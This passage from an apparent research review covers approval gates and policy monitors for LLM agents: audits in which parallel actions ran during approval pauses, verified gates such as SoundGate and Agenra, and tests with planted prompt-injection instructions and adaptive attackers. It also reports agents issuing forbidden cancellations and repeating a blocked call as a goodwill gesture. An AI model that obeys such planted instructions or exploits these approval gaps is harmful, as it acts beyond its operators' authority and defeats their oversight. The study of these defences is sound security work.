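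In the versions Khan tested, LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in timeout setting for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's usual deadline mechanism. The effect still occurred after the timeout report. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the work had finished, and only then reported a timeout. OpenAI's kit doesn't let developers set a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient for them but accurately reflects what the software can do.

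One possible fix is to rebuild the agent on a durable-execution engine, which records each finished piece of work so that a process can survive crashes. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known engine of this kind. It never repeated an effect, because on recovery it returns the recorded result instead of running the work again. But the parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval. Tools also still produced effects after cancellation, unless they regularly reported back to Temporal and so received the cancellation. Khan doesn't consider the approval result a breach of Temporal's guarantees, because its documentation never implies that one waiting branch pauses the others.

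### How often the leak would happen

The rate of leaks is the product of two factors:

P(leak) = P(parallel calls) × P(leak, given parallel calls).

The two factors are how often a model proposes the consequential action in the same turn as another call, and what the framework does when this happens.

To measure both factors, Khan connected four live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks chosen because they tend to produce parallel calls. Each model made 300 runs. The action ran during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. This happened in every run with parallel calls, so the second factor was 1. With GPT-4o, it was also 1 on LlamaIndex (121 of 121) and LangGraph.js (143 of 143).

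The second factor depends partly on how Khan arranged the workflow. The test put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If a developer puts the request directly before the action on a single branch, the action is downstream of the gate, and no downstream action ran early in the random workflows. Khan acknowledges that the mechanism already predicts a value close to 1 for this factor and treats the first factor as the uncertain one. So the 215 leaks are best read as a count of how often four models bundled their calls, on tasks that encourage bundling, in a workflow where bundling does harm.

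On tasks that Khan didn't write, the first factor was much lower. τ-bench is a public benchmark in which a model plays a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. GPT-4o and Claude produced 431 turns with tool calls, 71 of which contained a consequential call. None of the 71 paired the consequential call with a harmless lookup, the pattern behind the 215 leaks. The models tended to look up several things at once and then make changes one at a time. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in nine of its 52 consequential turns, but Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the everyday gap latent, meaning the framework would let the action through but the models seldom create the conditions for it.

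τ-bench may have lowered this figure, because its standard agent keeps only the first tool call of each turn and discards the rest. Khan recorded the calls before any were discarded, but the conversation history presumably showed the models a single call in every earlier turn, and they may have followed that pattern.

The high and low rates are compatible because the first factor depends heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each consist of two independent actions, such as deploying software and telling the team about it, it proposed both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Jobs with more than one action are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. A shop whose agent mostly answers questions might never have a leak, while one that tells its agent to "refund and notify" could have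 one on nearly every job if only the refund needs approval. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

An attacker can raise the first factor. Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases the refund went through during the approval pause, again with the approval request on a separate branch. The low rate on ordinary customer conversations is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe when it reads text from strangers.

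There is little evidence from real use. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 reports from other users that stop controls had failed. Most concern repeated effects or failed cancellations. Five concern parallel approval requests, but none describes an action that ran while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that victims may not notice or may blame the tool. That is possible, but the leak has no confirmed case outside the laboratory.

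### Whether the frameworks promised a barrier

A framework's maintainers could reply that they never said an approval request would pause the whole run. Parallel branches are meant to let work continue while one branch waits, and a developer who wants the email to wait can put it after the refund.

Khan answers by citing LangGraph's documentation, where LangChain writes that interrupts, its name for these approval requests, "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". In LangGraph, a graph is the whole workflow, so Khan reads this as a promise that every branch will pause. Khan adds that LangGraph's maintainers opened an issue about the missing barrier for simultaneous interrupts, which suggests that they see its absence as a shortcoming.

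This is a reasonable reading of LangGraph's wording, though not the only one. The same page explains that an interrupt raises an exception inside one node, a single piece of the workflow, so a careful reader might infer that the other nodes continue. For the other frameworks, Khan reports finding no documentation that says parallel actions continue during a pause, which is weaker evidence than an explicit promise that they stop.

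Khan also argues from common sense that someone who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" means that the refund shouldn't happen until they approve it. LangGraph does meet that expectation when the refund follows the approval request on the same branch. But it fails to meet the broader expectation that a paused run does nothing. Operators may well expect this too, since the run appears to have stopped on the approval screen.

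The dispute mainly affects who should fix the problem. If LangChain promised a barrier in LangGraph, the leak is a defect for the company to repair. Otherwise, every developer has to arrange the branches carefully. Khan takes no position on whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice, and notes that the operator faces the same problem either way.

### Changes since the audits

Before Khan's audit, LangChain's *LangGraph v0.4* had already let developers answer several interrupts at once, which helps when parallel tool calls each ask for approval. By July 2026, according to Khan, LangGraph's maintainers had also merged a partial fix for single interrupts and closed three bugs about parallel ones, but their own issue about the general barrier remained open as a possible enhancement. These changes help each answer reach the right request, but they don't hold back a parallel action that never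 asked for approval.

Khan argues that a general repair requires a framework either to run such branches one at a time, which loses the speed of running them in parallel, or to add a component that holds each action until somebody decides on it. Khan built SoundGate as such a component, and it runs outside the framework.

By November 2026, LangChain's documentation covered the repeat problem thoroughly. It warned that code before an interrupt runs again on resume and told developers to put side effects after the interrupt. It also recommended rereading prices, stock and policy after a long pause, which shortens the interval between check and use. It explained how to answer parallel interrupts but didn't warn that other actions in the same step go ahead while an interrupt awaits an answer. It also advised putting side effects in separate nodes where possible. This is safe if the separate node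 comes after the approval, but if it runs in parallel, the side effect can happen before approval.

The finding about argument values also seems to hold. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) cites the audit of three frameworks as evidence that defaults "lag behind" the research designs.

In the most substantial later audit, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approved actions run as well as whether rejected ones stay blocked. They used a later version of CrewAI than Khan did and tested its Flows feature, which attaches human feedback to a workflow step. All 672 rejected actions stayed blocked, but 336 of the 672 approved ones never ran, because after certain pauses CrewAI recorded the approval but failed to reschedule the step. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a reviewer approved two parallel cancellations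 in one combined reply, only one of them went through.

Neither failure violates any of Khan's four conditions, since nothing forbidden happened. Both failures still matter for security, because staff whose approved refunds keep getting lost may start paying customers by hand, outside the gate. LangGraph and the OpenAI kit completed nearly all of the comparable cases in tests by Deng and colleagues. Deng and colleagues tracked the calls under review, so their results don't conflict with Khan's result about other calls in the same step.

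Deng and colleagues tested a third framework, Agno, by approving a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, then letting another authorised payment settle first. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such cases with each of the three models tested. It had stored the approval without its condition.

Deng and colleagues also tested approval steps that users had built in public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting online services. They picked 100 workflows whose approval steps looked interpretable, so the sample can't be used to estimate a failure rate for n8n as a whole. Of the 59 in which they could compare "approve" with "reject", four carried out the action after a rejection. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, all without checking which button the reviewer had pressed. The fourth followed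 its rejection branch, but that branch wrote the status "Approved". An audit that only checked whether a workflow had an approval step would have passed all four.

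## Gates with machine-checked proofs

An audit finds only the faults that its tests trigger. Anderson's panel wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and a few recent gates are small enough for a computer to check proofs about them. Khan gives machine-checked proofs for the decision logic of SoundGate, the gate built to repair the leaks in agent frameworks. *Agenra* does the same for the core of a policy language. Other designs rely on tests or on an argument about how they are built.

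### Proof and exhaustive search

The shop's gate allows a refund of amount *a* only if *T* + *a* ≤ *L*, where *T* is the total refunded so far that day and *L* is the daily limit. To prove that *T* never exceeds *L*, it is enough to show that *T* starts within the limit and that no single step can raise it above the limit. A blocked refund leaves *T* unchanged, and an allowed one raises it to *T* + *a*, which the gate has just checked is at most *L*. This argument covers any number of refunds in any order. Arguments about real gates have many more cases, and human readers overlook gaps in them. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if a step is missing.

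In exhaustive search, also called model checking, an engineer describes the gate as a set of states and steps and fixes small sizes, such as two workers and three refunds. The model checker then tries every possible order of steps and tests the rule in each state it reaches. If the model lets two workers read *T* before either updates it, the checker will find the sequence that exceeds the limit. But the search covers only the sizes the engineer chose, so it can miss a fault that occurs only with three or more workers.

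Both methods depend on a specification that somebody wrote. The refund gate above accepts an amount of −5,000, which lowers *T* by 5,000 and allows another 5,000 dollars of refunds. *T* stays within *L* throughout, so the theorem is true, but it doesn't guarantee quite what the shop wanted. The proof also treats the check and the update as one step, so it doesn't apply to a program that does them separately.

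### SoundGate's four rules

A short wrapper around each tool submits the intended side effect to SoundGate and performs it only if SoundGate returns "release". The submission specifies the run, a key for the effect, such as `refund:4711`, and whether a person must approve the effect. SoundGate compares the submission with its records and applies four rules.

**Hold until decided.** If the effect needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives, while other work in the run continues. In the earlier example of a 400-dollar refund with a parallel email to the customer, SoundGate would hold the email only if the developer had also marked the email as needing approval.

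After a reviewer rejects an effect, SoundGate refuses every later submission with the same run and key. In Khan's test, a valid approval that arrived after the rejection did not reverse it.

SoundGate releases each combination of run and key only once. If LangGraph restarts a step and tries to charge a card again, SoundGate refuses. As with a payment provider's idempotency keys, this works only if the key stays the same on replay. The rule applies only within a run, so a customer who complains about the same kettle in two separate runs could get two refunds. Nor does it guarantee that a payment happens. If SoundGate crashes after recording a release but before its reply arrives, it will refuse the retry as a duplicate, and the customer won't be paid until somebody notices.

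Once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate drops the effects it was holding for that run and refuses new ones. A leftover thread may keep running, but SoundGate won't release any payment it requests. SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released.

None of these rules checks the account or the amount, so SoundGate would release a refund to an attacker once a staff member approved it.

### From the model to the running code

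Khan wrote a line-by-line model of the Rust program's decision logic. Verus, a verifier for Rust, proved that the rules hold for this model when requests arrive one at a time.

Because real requests overlap, Khan also modelled the gate in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. With two runs and two keys, the model has 729 reachable states. With four runs and three keys it has 74,805,201, which the model checker searched in about 29 minutes without finding a violation. The checker recognises states by short fingerprints, so it could skip a state that shares a fingerprint with another. The estimated chance of any such collision was about 0.2%. A further proof showed, as in the refund example, that no step leads from a good state to a bad one, whatever the number of runs and keys.

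These results apply to the model, but a shop would run the Rust program. To test whether the two behave the same way, Khan made an executable version of the model, gave it and the real gate the same random requests, and compared their answers and records after each one. They never differed in 12 million operations. For two runs and two keys, Khan also tried all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states and again found no differences.

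This is good evidence that the program matches the model, but it isn't a proof. If *n* random trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, here about one in four million operations. That bound applies only to operations drawn the way Khan's test drew them, in sequences averaging 60 operations over 48 combinations of run and key. A fault that appears only after a million refunds could escape such a test, and an attacker who knew of it could trigger it every time. A proof would have to show that the program and the model agree on every input. Khan tried a tool that analyses the Rust code directly, but it got stuck in the standard library's data structures before it reached the gate's own logic.

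The work did expose two real bugs. Random testing found the first, which occurred when a tool submitted a refund that needed approval, then submitted it again marked as needing none. SoundGate released the second submission but kept the first on hold, so a later approval released the refund a second time. Model checking found the other bug, in which a late rejection left an effect recorded as both released and rejected. Khan fixed both, then planted five faults to test the checks. The exhaustive comparison caught four. A tool that runs the real code through every ordering of two threads caught the fifth, which appeared only when a decision and a cancellation arrived together.

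The compiler, the standard library, the operating system and the disk remain on trust, as does the secret that authenticates approvals.

### Agenra: a policy with a memory

Agenra's rules do look at the contents of a call, and at where they came from. In its main example, an agent must send the public fields of a private report to Alice, once. The central lines of the policy are:

```
origin report_body { via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize }
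flow allow publish { to: sink carrying: { sensitivity: == Public } }
resolve target: Lookup() -> destination
message.send(@target) { args: [recipient, body] }
```

The first line requires the email body to come from `Sanitize`, the application's own function for keeping only the approved fields. The second allows only data labelled "Public" to be sent by email. The third takes the permitted address from one designated directory lookup. The fourth permits a message to that address, and only once, because that is the default when the line gives no number.

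Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to send Alice the raw report. The report is labeled "Confidential", so Agenra blocks the call. It also blocks a message to any other address and a second message to Alice. The agent can't paste in the raw report and call it the summary, because the agent refers to stored values by handle and Agenra looks them up itself.

Lean checks proofs about these decisions. They establish, for example, that an argument with an origin rule really came from the named function, and that each one-time approval works at most once. Many of the proofs concern the functions that actually run, which leaves a smaller gap between model and code than in SoundGate. But *Agenra* lists a good deal that remains on trust:

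- **Policy translation:** Python code converts the written policy into the form that the Lean core uses.
- **Transport:** Python sends each call to Lean and must then run exactly the call that Lean checked.
- **Tool adapters:** these must report every value a tool uses.
- **Tools:** each one must do only what it declares. In one test, a batch tool declared fewer effects than it performed, and Agenra let through a deletion that the declaration didn't mention.

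The proofs also assume that calls run one at a time, that `Sanitize` removes what it should, and that the directory holds Alice's real address.

The original policy lacked the `origin` line, so any public text could go to Alice in place of the report. Five calls captured from agent trials passed that version on replay, and the new line blocks all five. The repaired policy still lets an agent run `Sanitize` on a stranger's document and send Alice the result, because the line specifies the function that produced the body but not that function's input. The proofs about Agenra's core hold whichever policy the application installs.

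Memory also makes a policy harder to change. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete B and the second to delete A, and somebody widens the first to cover either. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the only permission that covers B. The agent can no longer delete A and then B, but it can delete A twice. Agenra can check in advance whether a change breaks an existing workflow. In a set of 51 hand-written changes, it certified all 21 that broke no workflow and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unwise. For example, raising Alice's limit to two breaks no workflow but permits a second email.

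### Rechecking at the moment of effect

Agents can work for hours, and the rules may change before they finish. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) addresses this with optimistic concurrency control, a database method in which everyone works from a copy and the system checks for conflicts at the end. The design has no machine-checked proof, and Salas tested it with processes on a single machine.

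An agent in this design can only submit proposals. Each proposal lists what the agent relied on, including the policy version, the facts about the customer, and the versions of the model and tools. A central service compares the list with the current state. If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal as stale, and the agent fetches the current state and redoes the work. Otherwise the service runs its current verifier. If the proposal passes, the service reserves an identifier for the effect and queues the command in one indivisible step.

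Suppose an agent spends twenty minutes preparing an 80-dollar refund, and a manager lowers the ceiling to 50 dollars in the meantime. The service rejects the refund, and the agent has to start again under the new ceiling. A change to the shipping rules wouldn't block the refund. In a test where a model was withdrawn, the service refused to use it in all eight tasks that depended on it, and each task then finished once with a replacement. Eight unaffected tasks continued.

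A rule that changes after the command enters the queue won't stop the refund. The refund is therefore still exposed to changes during the queue's short delay, but no longer during the agent's whole working time. The check also covers only what the agent's proposal lists. If the proposal omits the refund ceiling, the check won't catch a refund based on an outdated ceiling.

If the central service goes down, agents can keep computing, but nothing they do takes effect. Salas prefers this visible outage to agents acting on old permissions. Some organisations can't route everything through one service, so Salas also tested gateways that make decisions locally and are coordinated by a cluster of three control servers. The gateways made no wrong decisions while clocks stayed within their stated margin of error. When one clock exceeded that margin, a gateway that relied on time alone acted about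 26 milliseconds before the new policy took effect. When the cluster lost a majority of its servers, the gateways still allowed nothing improper, but recovery took 545 milliseconds against a target of 500. These times are short because the test was small. A gateway whose clock is an hour fast could presumably act an hour early.

### Permission by data origin

Agenra's `origin` rule, like other designs, makes permission depend on where an argument came from. The best known of these designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how CaMeL works.

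CaMeL uses two language models. The first turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. The second extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot send instructions to the first. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

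A planted instruction can't change the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the instruction. It can still change a value that the plan uses, and the tags, which record where each value came from, are meant to catch that. If the kettle complaint contains an attacker's account number, the number is tagged "customer email", and a policy that accepts accounts only from the order system will deny the refund. Tags don't show whether a value is true, so if an attacker has already changed the account number in the order system, it will have the right tag and the policy will accept it.

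*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies the use of Python as a weakness, because features such as exceptions make programs hard to analyse in advance and rule out strong guarantees about information flow. For example, if a plan stops with an error whenever the shop's balance is negative, a supplier who doesn't receive an expected email can infer that the balance may be negative, even though no tagged value left the shop.

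*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a gate that tracks the origins of data from outside the agent, without changing the agent's design. FORGE records which messages and tool results each event may depend on. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which every query on a finite set of facts has a definite answer. One rule blocks any outgoing message that depends, directly or through earlier steps, on both untrusted input and sensitive data. FORGE has no access to the model's internals, so it treats the model's output as depending on everything in the conversation so far. This avoids missing a dependency but can block harmless actions.

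Palumbo and colleagues measured the loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, some with planted instructions. They compared their rules with those of FIDES, another design that tracks information flow, but not with CaMeL's. In every row below, the agent (GPT-4o) also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added control | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
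|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with rules on individual arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with the FIDES rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The FIDES rules forbid consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. Under these rules, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without them. The loss comes from using stricter rules in place of exact rules about information flow, which a monitor must do according to Schneider's argument. The rules of Palumbo and colleagues instead check whether the user requested the effect and whether its target has an acceptable origin, which recovers 29 percentage points of task completion. Choosing tools in advance reduces task completion even less and prevents most of the attacks. But the attack text was fixed,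 and an adaptive attacker could target a tool that the task needs. The few attacks that still had an effect under FORGE involved the agent's final written reply, which the gate didn't check.

A gate can increase the number of tasks agents complete. On an airline customer-service benchmark, FORGE raised the completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, apparently because agents received an explanation with each refusal and could try again.

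### Checking whole plans, and writing the rules

A plan written as code can be checked before any of it runs. *Soteria* (2026) does this with Dafny, an automated verifier. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. Dafny has to show that the plan meets every tool's conditions, can't get stuck, and obeys the policy on every path. Suppose a plan refunds any amount under 200 dollars, but the refund tool accepts at most 100. A refund of 150 would pass the plan's test but break the tool's condition, so the plan fails verification before any money moves. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) also uses solvers to check agents against policies. Solvers are programs that determine whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

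Somebody still has to turn the company's written policy into logic. Palumbo and colleagues let a language model draft the rules, but warn that it may omit a clause or invent one, so people need to validate the result. *interwhen* (2026) has a model write a formal specification from the policy text, then a checking program in Lean with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out mismatches between the program and the specification, but the model also wrote the specification and may have misread the policy. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and the model writes "30 days of purchase", Lean will confirm that the program counts from the purchase date.

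The guarantees differ in strength, and each has its own way of failing:

| Work | What it establishes | Main assumptions | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Machine-checked proof of the four rules for a model of SoundGate, with tests linking the model to the code | Every tool submits its effects, and keys stay the same on replay | A tool without a wrapper, a mismatch the tests missed, or a stolen approval secret |
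| *Agenra* | Machine-checked proofs about origins, permissions and one-time approvals | The Python code is faithful, calls run one at a time, and tools declare all their effects | An undeclared effect, or agent code that can tamper with the gate's own process |
| Salas | Tests, without a machine-checked proof, in which the service rejected stale work | Proposals list everything they rely on, and every effect goes through the service | A missing dependency, a credential that works without the service, or, with local gateways, a bad clock |
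| CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* describes it | An argument from the design that untrusted text can't change the plan | Tags are correct, and the policy names the right sources | False data in a source that the policy trusts |
| Palumbo and colleagues | An argument from the design that an action the rules deny doesn't run | FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every dependency | A connection opened outside the monitored libraries, or a missing dependency |
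| *Soteria* | An automated proof that a given plan obeys the policy and the tools' conditions | Tools behave as their contracts state | A tool that breaks its contract |
| *interwhen* | A machine-checked proof that the checking program matches its specification | The specification matches the written policy | A misreading of the policy |

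## Experiments with the gate switched on and off

By running the same tasks with the gate on and off, researchers can measure how often an agent proposes something forbidden and whether it can still finish its work after a refusal. A proof about the gate doesn't show either. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu ran this comparison with four small gates in front of an airline's booking agent, and the agent completed more tasks with the gates than without them. Palumbo and colleagues found the same with FORGE in their airline tests.

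### Tools that carry out forbidden calls

The tasks come from the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, which Khan used. In each of 50 tasks, the agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and looks up and changes bookings in a database. According to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses these tasks, a run succeeds only if the agent tells the customer every fact the task requires and leaves the database exactly as a reference solution would, so a single extra cancellation fails the run.

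The airline's tools are policy-permissive, meaning they carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. The model receives the rules about who may cancel in a text document. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) points out that this document warns twice that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules itself.

If the model overlooks a rule, the tool makes the forbidden change and returns no error. Reddy and colleagues call the result a silent wrong state, meaning that the database is wrong but nothing in the log indicates a problem. With gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, 78% of the observed failures were silent. Some of these may not have broken a rule, since an agent that books the wrong flight also leaves a wrong database and no error.

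The four gates cover these rules:

- **Cancellation eligibility:** the fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown must permit the cancellation.
- **Baggage allowance:** the agent may not misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
- **Passenger count:** the agent may not change the number of passengers on a booking.
- **Read before write:** the agent must look up a record before changing it.

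Each gate is a short Python function. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It doesn't call a model or change anything.

### One forbidden cancellation

In task 48, a customer wants to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify, and gives a false time to make it look as if it does. According to Zhang and colleagues, a booking qualifies if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. With the gates on, events unfold like this:

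1. The model believes the customer and generates a call to `cancel_reservation` with the booking number.
2. The software that dispatches tool calls holds the call and runs the gates in order.
3. The cancellation gate reads the booking in the database, including its real date, and finds that it doesn't qualify.
4. The cancellation tool never runs. In place of its result, the agent receives a rejection with the reason.
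5. The agent can now explain the refusal to the customer, and the booking stays as it was.

With the gates, gpt-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-4.1 solved this task in all 16 runs. Without them, no configuration solved it more than once in 16. Repeating the rule in the model's instructions would probably not have helped, because the model's mistake was about the date, not the rule.

This also explains how a gate can raise the success rate. A forbidden cancellation permanently fails the task here, so the agent can still succeed if the gate blocks it.

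### How much the success rate rose

Reddy and colleagues ran every task several times in each condition:

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

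The repeat on new seeds makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gpt-4o-mini result. But the repeat used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers wrote the gates from the policy that those tasks test, so the gates might do less well on new tasks. Reddy and colleagues call the gpt-5.2 result suggestive. Nobody repeated those runs, and their interval almost includes zero.

The gates made a larger difference to consistency. gpt-4o-mini succeeded in all five attempts on 4 of the 50 tasks (8%) without the gates and on 13 (26%) with them. A deployed agent gets one attempt at each customer's request, so an agent that succeeds only some of the time is hard to rely on.

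A gate can affect a run only if it fires, meaning that it rejects a call. The overall gain is therefore roughly

share of tasks on which a gate fires × gain on those tasks.

With gpt-4o-mini, a gate fired at least once on 26 of the 50 tasks. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, a gain of 19.2 points, which accounts for 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall (26/50 × 19.2). The rest comes from the other 24 tasks, where success rose from 46.7% to 51.7% although no gate fired. The gates can't have caused that rise, so it is a useful measure of how much scores vary by chance. A cautious estimate of the gates' effect is therefore about ten points.

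Gpt-5.2 proposed forbidden changes less often, but it still triggered a gate in 43 of its 250 runs. On the 18 tasks where a gate fired, its success rate rose from 33.3% without gates to 66.7% with them, though it did worse on three of those tasks. On the tasks where no gate fired, it did slightly worse than it had without gates.

### Gate precision

The precision of a gate is the share of its blocks that were right:

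precision = correct blocks / all blocks.

To measure it, Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the reference solution for the task. They counted a block as correct if the call does not appear in the reference solution, and as a false block if it does. They also tested how the success rate changed when they removed each gate in turn from a set of five (the four above and a candidate gate for the cheapest fares).

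| Gate | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 of 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Passenger count | 9 of 9 | 100% | +4 |
| Basic economy (candidate only) | 15 of 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Read before write | 70 of 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 2 of 42 | 5% | +3 |

The baggage gate was nearly always wrong. Like the cancellation gate, it is deterministic, so it would make the same 40 mistakes again on the same calls. An airline that installed all four gates because together they raised success would also refuse legitimate baggage changes, and would find out only by auditing each gate separately.

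Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. Its 161 correct blocks make this plausible, but the removal test supports it only weakly. Removing the gate lowered scores by two points, but scores shifted by five points even on tasks where no gate fired. Chance may also explain why scores seemed to improve when the passenger gate was removed, even though that gate never made a mistake.

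Precision doesn't count missed violations, so a gate that blocks only one call a year has perfect precision if that call was a violation. Zhang and colleagues measured what a similar gate missed by replaying its rules over 200 recorded airline conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. In 41 of them, the agent's only wrong changes were extra ones, and the rules caught 28 of these conversations. The rules fired in 48 conversations overall, 44 of which had gone wrong.

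### Where blocking didn't help

On task 39, gpt-4o-mini failed all five attempts with the gate on. It kept trying actions that the gate rejected instead of finding a plan that the policy allows. The gate protected the database each time, but the customer's request went unresolved.

The benchmark's shop tasks served as a control because the shop's tools already enforce many of their own rules. A forbidden cancellation, for example, returns an error and changes nothing. On eight of these tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a bug in their gate, which blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. A gate that repeats a tool's own check adds little and can introduce mistakes.

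The airline gates fail open, meaning they allow an action if their own code crashes. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that faulty gate code wouldn't add false blocks, which is reasonable in an experiment on success rates. But this choice weakens their claim that a gate is guaranteed to block a known kind of forbidden change, because a booking record unusual enough to crash the gate would let the change through. For refunds or deletions, most designers would want a crash to block the action.

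### Refusing an action or explaining the rule

Each rejection came with a reason, so some of the gain may have come from the explanation rather than the block. Reddy and colleagues didn't separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues did, on the same kind of airline tasks with the open model Qwen3-235B. They used one set of 16 rules, which the model had drafted from the policy document, and varied only how the rules reached the agent. Each condition had 100 runs.

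| What the agent received | Success | Forbidden changes that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy document | 39% | 26 |
| Also a list of relevant facts and rules with each lookup | 52% | 4 |
| Also a warning, after which a repeated call would run | 49% | 8 |
| Also a refusal from the gate | 54% | 0 |

Most of the gain in completed tasks could be achieved without blocking anything. The three success rates from 49% to 54% are too close to rank, but only refusal stopped every change the rules forbade. In one run with warnings, the customer claimed that a colleague had already promised the cancellation, and the agent repeated the forbidden call as a goodwill gesture. Showing the agent the rules might be enough for a company that cares mainly about finished tasks, but a company that can't reverse the action needs the gate to refuse it.

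The same gate made no clear difference to a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded in 73.0% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. That model broke one of the rules in only 7 of 200 runs without the gate. Most of its errors were wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes the customer was entitled to make.

Gates can also reduce success. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran GPT 5.4 on the airline tasks with and without code checks from an earlier project called ToolGuard. The checks lowered average success from 64.0% to 57.5%. They raised it from 86.5% to 96.9% on requests that the agent should refuse, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on requests that required a permitted change. The agent did become more consistent, as the share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded rose from 46% to 52%. Kang and colleagues were testing ToolGuard as a rival to their own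 system, but they used the checks as its developers had released them. Gates written for the same airline can evidently help or hurt, probably depending on the quality of their rules.

### Attacks on ScopeGate

Benchmark customers sometimes lie, but they aren't trying to break the gate. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate against calls that were. Its five checks, described earlier, run in this order:

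```
1. unlisted tool                 -> deny
2. unapproved argument value     -> deny
3. amount out of range           -> deny
4. required key missing          -> deny
5. no failed check and no error  -> allow; otherwise deny
```

ScopeGate keeps no running total, so it would pass all ten of the 900-dollar refunds in the earlier example. It also allows any value for an argument that the policy doesn't restrict.

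One test used 48 fixed calls that varied the form of names and values, tried unusual amounts, or left out the required key. ScopeGate denied all 48 after the "not a number" fault was repaired.

In the other test, a language model played the attacker. It received the reason for each denial and could adjust its next attempt. In 40 rounds it produced 29 unauthorised calls, nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. ScopeGate denied all the unauthorised calls and allowed the harmless ones. In ten separate trials with legitimate requests, ScopeGate wrongly blocked none.

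Suppose each unauthorised attempt had an independent chance *p* of getting through. The chance that all 29 fail is then (1 − *p*)²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest *p* that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 9.8%.

So the test can't rule out a success rate of almost one in ten for this attacker. Zero false blocks out of 10 leaves an upper bound of about 26% on the false-block rate. Even these bounds favor the gate, because the attacker's attempts weren't independent. Each one built on the replies to earlier ones. A more skilled attacker might succeed more often. Mellafe Zuvic likewise limits the claim to the calls tested and the attacker's budget.

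The true rate may well be much lower, because the algorithm has few places where an unapproved account could get through. The number 29 is not itself evidence of a lower rate.

### A public contest against a banking agent

*Before the Tool Call* reports the largest test by number of attempts, a contest in which members of the public tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers it shouldn't. There were five levels, with a $5,000 prize for breaking the hardest. The gate followed the Open Agent Passport, a specification in which each agent carries a signed list of the actions it may take and their limits.

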